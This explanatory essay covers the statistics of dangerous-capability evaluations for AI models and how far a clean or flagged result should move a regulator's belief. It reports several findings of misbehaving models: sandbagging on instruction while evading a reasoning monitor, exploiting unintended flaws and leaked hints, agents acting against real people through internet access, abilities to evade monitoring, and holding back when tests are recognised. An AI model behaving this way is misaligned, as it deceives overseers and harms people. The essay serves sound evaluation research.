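# How much a safety evaluation can persuade a regulator when its tests are noisy

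## Dangerous-capability tests and the people who rely on them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The company that built the model (the developer) usually runs these tests before release. If the result is worrying, the developer can add safeguards or hold the model back. A reassuring result gives the developer an argument for release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "inability" argument, meaning that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm, so no special precautions are necessary.

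AI companies increasingly use outside evaluators' results to show governments that their models are safe enough to deploy, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A regulator, meaning here any public body that uses test results to make decisions about a model, must then judge how much to trust a reassuring result. That depends on how often the test is wrong, and in which direction.

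### What the tests look like

In September 2026 OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra along with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers biology, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

One of the biology tests has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the questions. OpenAI set its cut-off at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored 55.78%. The test is based on the premise that a novice trying to make a known pathogen would get stuck on practical laboratory problems, so a model that can troubleshoot them removes an obstacle.

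One of OpenAI's tests for cyber attack was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to build a working attack. It gets five attempts at each flaw, and earns full marks if any attempt lets it run code of its choosing on the target. Astra scored 100%.

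For the AI research test, OpenAI collected 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and asked Astra to find and fix them. Astra scored 78.05%, below OpenAI's cut-off.

A cut-off turns a score into either a flag, which is a sign of the dangerous capability, or a clean result, which is the absence of such a sign. Astra's virology score was a flag and its debugging score was a clean result. After weighing all its tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the High level of concern in biology and the more serious Critical level in cybersecurity, but was below High in AI research.

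### Who runs them

Developers test their own models and also have outside groups test them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra's biology capabilities, and the security firm Irregular tested its hacking ability. On one Irregular test suite, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model.

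Governments have their own testers. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and ten other countries now have similar bodies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In a separate American process that covers only hacking, under an executive order of June 2026, participating developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to models that meet a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists'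 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

### From model to decision

A regulator's decision about a model depends on a test of the model, a report of the test, and the belief the regulator forms from the report. Errors can enter at any of these steps.

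Most of the research concerns the link between model and test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual procedure into four steps: evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, try to get the model to do those tasks, and act if it succeeds. Evaluators may miss the route an attacker would take, or choose a proxy that is a poor stand-in. In one OpenAI biology test, the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve, a task the company says is not directly relevant to a threat. An uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, comes closer to the harmful act, and OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory trials of this kind may change its conclusion about Astra's biology capabilities.

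Then there is elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the best it can do in a test, through prompting, tools or extra training. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like a wrong answer to an automatic grader. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63.33%, comfortably under the cut-off of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.00%. So the outcome on this test turned from clean to flag on a choice about scoring. (OpenAI went with the cautious reading.)

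Errors at this link can also raise scores. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different, publicly known flaw from a later year and used it to break in. OpenAI therefore thinks the perfect score may be inflated. In another test, since retired, some interim versions of the model picked up a hint about the answer from the name of a variable the testers had left in the environment.

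Reporting a test result involves a good deal of discretion. OpenAI reports 55.78% for Astra on the virology questions, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio, working with a pre-release version, reports 57.8% on its virology test after leaving out refused questions. All of these figures are defensible and exceed the cut-off, but if the cut-off had been 60%, the treatment of refusals would have decided the outcome. The cut-off is also a matter of judgment. OpenAI relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set cut-offs for several of its newer biology tests, and it calls these cut-offs preliminary. A developer can also choose which runs to report.

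A regulator can misread an accurate report. Britain's institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it. But the institute added that it had had little time, had not finished testing the model as an agent, and was making no claim about how well monitoring would work overall. An official who forgets these qualifications will believe more than the institute claimed. Officials can also easily misread a clean result, taking the testers' failure to find a capability to mean that the model does not have it.

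A regulator with an accurate belief can still decide badly by tolerating too much risk or too little. Many public bodies receive test results but cannot block a model's release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute cannot even compel a company to share a model.

### Random and systematic error

Random error comes from luck, because a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, and a test contains only some of the questions it could have included. OpenAI's debugging test has 41 bugs, so getting one more or one fewer right moves the score by 2.4 percentage points. These errors raise scores about as often as they lower them, so they average out over many trials. Quadrupling the number of trials halves the typical random error if the trials are independent.

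Systematic error pushes every trial in the same direction, so running more trials does not reduce it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a common class of memory flaws. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. Running the original test a thousand times would have produced a very precise estimate of 5%, still far below what the model could do with better tools.

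The same paper describes a limit on what statistics can do here. If a model correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test, evaluators can predict that it will do about as well on other questions from the same set. But real attacks do not come from that set. The error bars around a score account for chance in which questions were drawn, but not for how the questions differ from real attacks.

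A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Astra's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to do badly. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, an automated monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had sandbagged. The experiment is not evidence that Astra sandbags without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag.

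Safety precautions can bias a test's results. Britain's AI Security Institute used to give models internet access in some hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents had used that access to act against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions were surely right, but a test that gives a model fewer tools than an attacker would have will tend to understate what an attacker could do.

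Because many of these errors hide capabilities, failing to find a capability is weaker evidence than finding one. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, and OpenAI also describes its own results as a lower bound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. A clean result from a test that usually catches dangerous models still makes danger less likely, by an amount that depends on the test's error rates.

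### What the developer wants and what it knows

A developer earns money from releasing a model and loses money with each week of delay. If the model contributes to a catastrophe, the developer suffers too, but most of the damage falls on people who never bought the product. A regulator answers to those people and collects none of the revenue, and the public is more likely to blame it for allowing a disaster than for delaying a useful model. So the developer and the regulator can look at the same evidence, agree on the probability of danger, and still disagree about release.

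The people who rely on these tests rarely have the same evidence. The developer knows what went into the training data, has the results of every internal test, and can study versions of the model that do not refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often can only query a model and read its answers, receive little information that they can verify, and have days rather than weeks. Britain's institute and the evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have reasons besides concealment to limit access, since deeper access can leak trade secrets, takes up staff time and may delay a launch. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the developer or the evaluator. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies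 had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

Developers, as well as regulators, can be unsure whether a model is dangerous. Developers train their models rather than writing in the capabilities by hand, so they have to test a model to learn what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart remark that sometimes even testing doesn't tell them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after a few days of internal tests, it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it more uncertain.

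When a developer reports a clean result, the model may be safe, the developer may sincerely believe a wrong result, or the developer may have reason to doubt the result and have kept quiet. The report can look identical in each case, which complicates the regulator's job.

### A running example

Suppose a regulator is considering a new model. Before seeing any test result, it puts the probability that the model is dangerous (the prior) at 20%. The developer then runs a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

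| | Flag | Clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | 80% | 20% (the miss rate) |
| Safe model | 10% (the false-alarm rate) | 90% |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous models that get a clean result, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe models that get flagged. The numbers are round and illustrative, not measurements of any real test. The example also simplifies by treating danger as a yes-or-no property and ignoring safeguards. In practice, a developer may add safeguards to a model with a dangerous capability and release it, as OpenAI did with Astra.

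A 20% miss rate could result from chance or from poor elicitation. Repeating the test will catch many of the dangerous models that were missed by chance, but if elicitation was poor, a second run with the same prompts and tools will mostly miss the same models.

Once the result is in, the regulator should use Bayes' rule to revise its 20% prior. The rule combines the prior with the test's two error rates to give a revised probability, called the posterior. After a clean result, the regulator needs the posterior probability that the model is dangerous, which depends on the prior as well as on the test. People often confuse this with the miss rate, which is the probability that a dangerous model gets a clean result.

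## How far one test result can change a belief

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A 20% chance of danger means one dangerous model for every four safe ones, so the odds of danger are 1 to 4, or 0.25. To take a test result into account, the regulator multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is if the model is dangerous, divided by how probable it is if the model is safe:

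posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the running example, 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones get a clean result, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.22. It lowers the odds that the model is dangerous from 0.25 to 0.056, which is a probability of 5.3%. (The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.) A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.10, or 8. It raises the odds from 0.25 to 2, which is a probability of 66.7%.

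If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones will flag 160 dangerous models and 80 safe ones. Of the 760 models with clean results, 40 (5.3%) are dangerous. A third of the flagged models are safe, despite the low false positive rate, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones four to one.

The value of a clean result depends mostly on the miss rate. Halving the miss rate to 10% would lower the risk after a clean result from 5.3% to 2.7%, while eliminating false alarms would lower it only to 4.8%. The value of a flag depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Halving that rate would raise the risk after a flag from 66.7% to 80%, while eliminating misses would raise it only to 71.4%. So a developer that wants its clean results to count for more should put its effort into better elicitation, which lowers the miss rate.

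The prior matters too. After a clean result, a regulator that starts at 50% drops to 18.2%, and one that starts at 5% drops to 1.2%. The two regulators can disagree about the model and still agree on the likelihood ratio, because it depends only on the test's error rates.

A regulator also cannot expect a test to lower its estimate of the risk on average. In the example, the estimate has a 76% chance of falling to 5.3% and a 24% chance of rising to 66.7%, which average out to the original 20%.

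### Repeating the test

If the runs are independent, a second clean run multiplies the odds by 0.22 again, which lowers the risk to 1.2%, and a third lowers it to 0.3%. A developer could then reach almost any level of reassurance with a few days of computing. Independence here means that a dangerous model that passed one run is no more likely than other dangerous models to pass the next.

That assumption fails if poor elicitation caused some of the misses. Suppose that half of the misses recur on every run. Then 10 out of 100 dangerous models pass every time. Each of the other 90 has a one-in-nine chance of passing a given run, which accounts for the other 10 misses on average. However often the developer repeats the test, at least 10% of dangerous models will pass every run, compared with at most 100% of safe models. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot fall below 0.1, and repeating the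 test cannot reduce the risk below 2.4%.

Even 2.4% is optimistic. Safe models have a 10% chance of a false alarm on each run, and if those alarms strike at random, a long string of clean results starts to look suspicious. The risk is 3.3% after two clean runs, but by the tenth it has climbed back to 6.7%, higher than after the first. A safe model should have had about two false alarms in 22 runs. If it has had none, the regulator is back at 20%, since a record that perfect is about as likely to come from a dangerous model that the test cannot catch. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect with examples from archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. They found that once a systemic failure is possible, more unanimous evidence can lower confidence in a hypothesis. (If the false alarms instead hit the same safe models every time, the risk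 in the example levels off at 2.7% and doesn't climb back.)

A regulator would learn more from a test with different weaknesses than from another repeat of the original, because the new test might catch some of the ten models that always pass the original.

### Rare harms

For many harms, the regulator needs to know a rate, such as how often a model helps with requests it should refuse.

If a model does harm on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So a tester who sees no harm in n prompts can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, since any higher rate would have produced at least one harm at least 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Missing data as data* credits it to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, whose 1983 article was titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything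 All Right?". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety methods, traces discussion of the rule back to 1975. Drug companies use it, under regulatory requirements, to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials.

Under this rule, the number of runs needed rises quickly as the failure rate to be shown gets smaller. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. For ordinary software, testers can sometimes reduce this number by proving mathematically that most inputs cannot cause a failure and sampling only from the rest.

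*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to red-teaming, the practice of trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security vendor, and so is not disinterested, but the mathematics is simple enough to check by hand.

The central idea is the "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can move the odds under a fixed testing budget. For a set of n prompts, the most reassuring result possible is zero harms (a clean sheet). Its likelihood ratio is

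[(1 − harm rate of a dangerous model) ÷ (1 − harm rate of a safe model)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 harmful prompts. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance of responding harmfully to each one, and a safe model has a 0.5% chance. If a model gives no harmful responses, the likelihood ratio (dangerous to safe) is 0.07, which lowers a regulator's probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 1.8%. If the chances are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, and the same result lowers that probability only to 16%.

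By the rule of three, zero harms in 520 prompts shows that the harm rate is probably below 0.57%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1%, which is within that limit, has a 59.4% chance of producing no harms in 520 prompts. At that rate, it would give about a thousand harmful answers per million such requests, so a regulator that took the test result to mean "no harmful behaviour" would be badly wrong.

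Kaur calculates how many prompts a model must answer without doing harm for the result to change a belief by a given amount, again assuming that a safe model does harm half as often as a dangerous one.

| What the clean sheet achieves | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
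| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Fewer than 5% of models with this harm rate would pass | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

If a harm is ten times rarer, the test must be about ten times larger to provide the same evidence. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a test that finds no harm cannot halve the odds that the model is unsafe if the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Nobody knows whether the most catastrophic kinds of misuse are that rare, and Kaur does not claim that they are. How far the regulator should require the odds to fall depends on how bad a wrong approval would be compared with a needless delay.

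A test with no harmful responses would be modestly stronger evidence of safety if the safe model never did harm, rather than doing half as much as the dangerous one. The number of prompts needed in the first three rows of the table would roughly halve. In the 0.1% case, such a result on AdvBench would lower the regulator's probability that the model is dangerous to 13% instead of 16%.

### A clean sheet against one failure

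Kaur shows that whether one observed failure is stronger evidence than an unbroken run of passes depends on how common the harm is. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong at a harm rate of about 0.13%. Above that rate, a test with no failures is the stronger evidence, because a dangerous model would probably have failed at least once. At a harm rate of 1%, a test with no failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, measured on a logarithmic scale.

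But that last comparison is a bit strange, because at 1% both results are evidence of safety. In 520 prompts, a dangerous model should produce about five harmful outputs and a safe one between two and three, so one failure is fewer than you would expect from either.

When the harm rate is below 0.13%, one failure is stronger evidence than a result with no failures, and the gap widens quickly as the rate falls. At a harm rate of 0.1%, one failure raises the regulator's probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 28%, while a clean result lowers it to 16%. At 0.01%, one failure carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result. But a single failure at most doubles the odds of danger here, because the safe model also fails occasionally.

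For dangerous capabilities, the regulator often wants to know whether the model can do something at all, and one reproduced success nearly settles that. If the procedure would produce a false success only 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 100, which raises the regulator's belief that the model has the capability from 20% to 96%. A test with no successes has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if even a capable model would rarely have succeeded. This fits Barnett and Thiergart's point that tests cannot put an upper bound on what a model can do. A test that finds no harmful behavior does put an upper bound on how often the model will do harm, but only on prompts like the ones in the test.

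### When the prompts resemble each other

The formulas above treat every prompt as a fresh draw. Test writers often produce many versions of a prompt from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so 520 prompts may hold much less information than the number suggests. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation within a group

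If the 520 prompts come in groups of 25 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The test then gives as much information as about 153 independent prompts, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur warns that this correction is rough and recommends modelling the correlation directly when an exact limit matters.

Repeated runs of the same task cause the same problem. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents never broke a certain rule in 456 runs, which covered only 114 different tasks. The upper limit on the rate of violations is 2.6% if we count tasks, but 0.66% if we count runs as though they were independent. The limit also applies only to the rule as written. The agents never broke another rule, which told them to check usage before refuelling, but in one run the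 agent checked and then refuelled despite what the reading showed.

Confusion about what to count can make a published number hard to use. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2 said that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal, after the company sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive responses, so they would want to know what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful, but the report does not give enough information to work that out.

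None of these corrections deals with the possibility that real prompts differ in kind from test prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' queries. Most of those users were not trying to cause harm, so the tests may still be close to what attackers write. Without some reason to think so, a test with no failures gives no upper bound on how often harm will occur in real use.

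### Proving that a capability is absent

Developers usually report that their testers failed to find a capability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out what it would take to make the stronger claim that the model lacks it. They set a threshold, such as success on 1% of attempts, and presume that the model is at or above it. The developer then has to collect enough evidence to reject that presumption with a small chance of error.

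A single success does not rule out a low success rate, but the developer then needs more trials to show it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 trials with no successes or 473 with one. Testing several capabilities at once also requires more trials, since each test is another chance to clear a model by mistake. To keep the total chance of such a mistake to 5% across ten capabilities, the simplest correction allows each test an error rate of 0.5%, and each then needs 528 trials with no successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support the policy claims that went with them.

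They also propose a sequential test, in which the tester updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops as soon as it crosses a limit fixed in advance. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average, with the same guarantees.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) prove in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that no stopping rule can reduce the number of clean trials needed below a certain minimum, even if the tester chooses each trial in light of the earlier ones. In the simplest case, a one-step task with a single attempt, showing that the success rate is below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 298 clean trials on average, almost the same as the 299 in a fixed test. The 40% saving must therefore apply to larger tests, such as those that allow an occasional success.

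Their paper is mainly about what happens when an attacker gets many attempts. Because an agent rarely completes the whole of a long task, testers often split the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position at each one. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten trials at each. If every failure sends an attacker's agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. So a regulator that reads "0 out of 40" also needs to know how much progress an attacker would lose after a failed attempt. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the testers' prepared positions, which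 the test does not check.

### Tests that discriminate better

Adding prompts only slowly raises the limit on how far a test result can change a regulator's belief. It often takes less effort to improve how well each trial distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones.

Suppose an expert team works on a model until it either elicits the harmful behaviour or gives up, and that it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. These rates are illustrative and do not come from any real red team. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match this when the harm rate is 0.1%. By the same measure, the clean result in the running example is equivalent to about 3,000 prompts.

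A team that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones learns little from a failed campaign, despite its high success rate. Five such failures are weaker evidence of safety than one failed campaign by the more discriminating team. Developers that report only how often attacks succeed against dangerous models omit the success rate against safe ones, which the regulator also needs.

A hundred messages from an expert count as one trial if each builds on the last. A second trial has to start from scratch with a different person or random seed.

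Five failed campaigns by the discriminating team would cut the odds of danger by a factor of 59,049 if their errors were independent, but the campaigns share flaws, which makes that figure meaningless. If just 1% of dangerous models always withstand this style of attack, no number of campaigns can cut the odds by more than a factor of 100. This could happen if a model recognises that it is being tested and holds back. All the results then depend on that one behaviour, and further tests of any type that the model recognises add very little.

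To judge how much evidence a failed attack provides, testers need to know how often the attack works on a dangerous model. They can measure this directly with a positive control, a model known to have the capability. They run the same procedure on it and record how often they detect the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results.

The rule of three also applies to positive controls. If a procedure catches ten control models out of ten, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%, and showing a miss rate below 1% would take 299 control models without a miss. The controls must also resemble the model under test. A developer might train a control to show a capability openly, and a procedure that catches it every time could still miss a model that hides the same capability. The false-alarm rate is even harder to measure, because measuring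 it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe. But when the result is clean, the false-alarm rate matters much less than the miss rate.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion real prompts would include about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, use this example to explain why testers would like to forecast failures without having to see them.

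Forecasting is possible because a model's chance of complying with a harmful request carries information that a yes-or-no result leaves out. A model that refuses may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying, or one in a billion. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

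Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so the same team used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collected answers from that version, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This let them estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack, and another AI model that can reliably judge which answers are harmful.

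Test results can also be extrapolated to prompts that nobody has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability p that each test prompt would produce the harmful behaviour and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score was roughly linear in that score. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. For example, a test of 1,000 prompts can give a forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000.

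The paper tests the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000, the estimate for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The estimate was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. But the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The paper does not test forecasts for sets more than a thousand times larger than the test set, and it assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. Attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption.

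The method failed when Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. One likely cause is that real use contains rare kinds of prompt that a small test misses, and a line fitted to ordinary prompts cannot predict how a model will respond to an unusual one. A small change in wording can be enough to change the response. Angell and colleagues found that rephrasing one request about spreading xenophobia, with no attempt at trickery, raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from less than one in a million to 19%.

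Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In an experiment where users tried to extract a secret password from a small model, this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. A regulator would have reason to be careful with such a forecast, because the developer would have trained the model on the same score the regulator relies on. The researchers acknowledge that a model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply, and they suggest checking the model with measurements not used in training.

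## How large the errors are in real tests

Nobody has measured the full miss rate of a dangerous-capability test, since that would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous. Researchers have instead measured individual errors, which shift results by amounts ranging from a tenth to a factor of ten.

### Too few tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes detailed error estimates for its best-known measure, the time horizon. METR tests a model on software tasks, rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon reflects general technical ability rather than any particular harm, but it is relevant to the risks from AI systems that act on their own.

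In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. METR finds the h and β that best fit the model's record. To see how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite, METR resamples the tasks and attempts at random, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that covers 95% of the estimates.

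The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
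| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h | 12 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR's suite had few tasks that were hard enough for the model. A task helps to locate a model's horizon only if the model could plausibly pass or fail it. Opus 4.6 passed most of the short tasks, so its estimate depended on a few dozen long ones. Of the suite's 228 tasks, only 31 took people eight hours or more, and none took over 30 hours. A model with a 40-hour horizon would produce much the same record on this suite as one with a 60-hour horizon, which is why the interval extends so much further above the estimate than below it. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

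An inability argument depends on the top of the interval. Suppose a regulator worried about any model with a horizon above 24 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is half that, but the interval extends far past 24 hours.

This kind of error can go in either direction, and adding tasks reduces it. When METR raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 21 hours to 12, while the estimate rose by only half an hour. But models kept improving, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

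Testers without enough hard tasks may have to base their conclusions on very few. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this conclusion mainly on one task and what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview.

Rerunning the same tasks reduces random error less than adding new ones. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If it passes the inconsistent ones half the time, unlimited reruns would cut the random error in its average score by only 18% compared with running each task once. Doubling the number of tasks would cut it by 29%.

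Developers' own tests are often smaller than METR's. GPT-6 Astra fixed 32 of the 41 bugs (78%) in OpenAI's debugging test. If those bugs are a fair sample of the ones OpenAI's researchers run into, the 95% interval is about 63% to 88%. The simplest textbook formula for such intervals is unreliable near 0% and 100%. Astra exploited all 41 flaws in ExploitBench, so the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that Astra could never fail. The rule of three gives a better estimate, which is that Astra's success rate on flaws like these is probably above 93%.

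### Choices in the analysis

Two competent analysts can get quite different answers from the same data. METR reanalysed the results for Opus 4.6 in several ways.

| Analysis | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 12 h |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 h |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only the tasks METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
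| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, the model's horizon in the second row got shorter when METR improved the model's record. The standard curve assumes near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve extends further to the right before it drops to one half. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the horizon.

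The correction in the third row is for errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are the most likely to be overestimates, so a model that can do tasks near the top of the suite will tend to look better than it is. METR is very unsure how large this effect is. When it added a similar amount of noise, the estimate sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled.

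Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop from leaving them out mostly reflects a handful of machine-learning tasks that Opus 4.6 happens to be good at.

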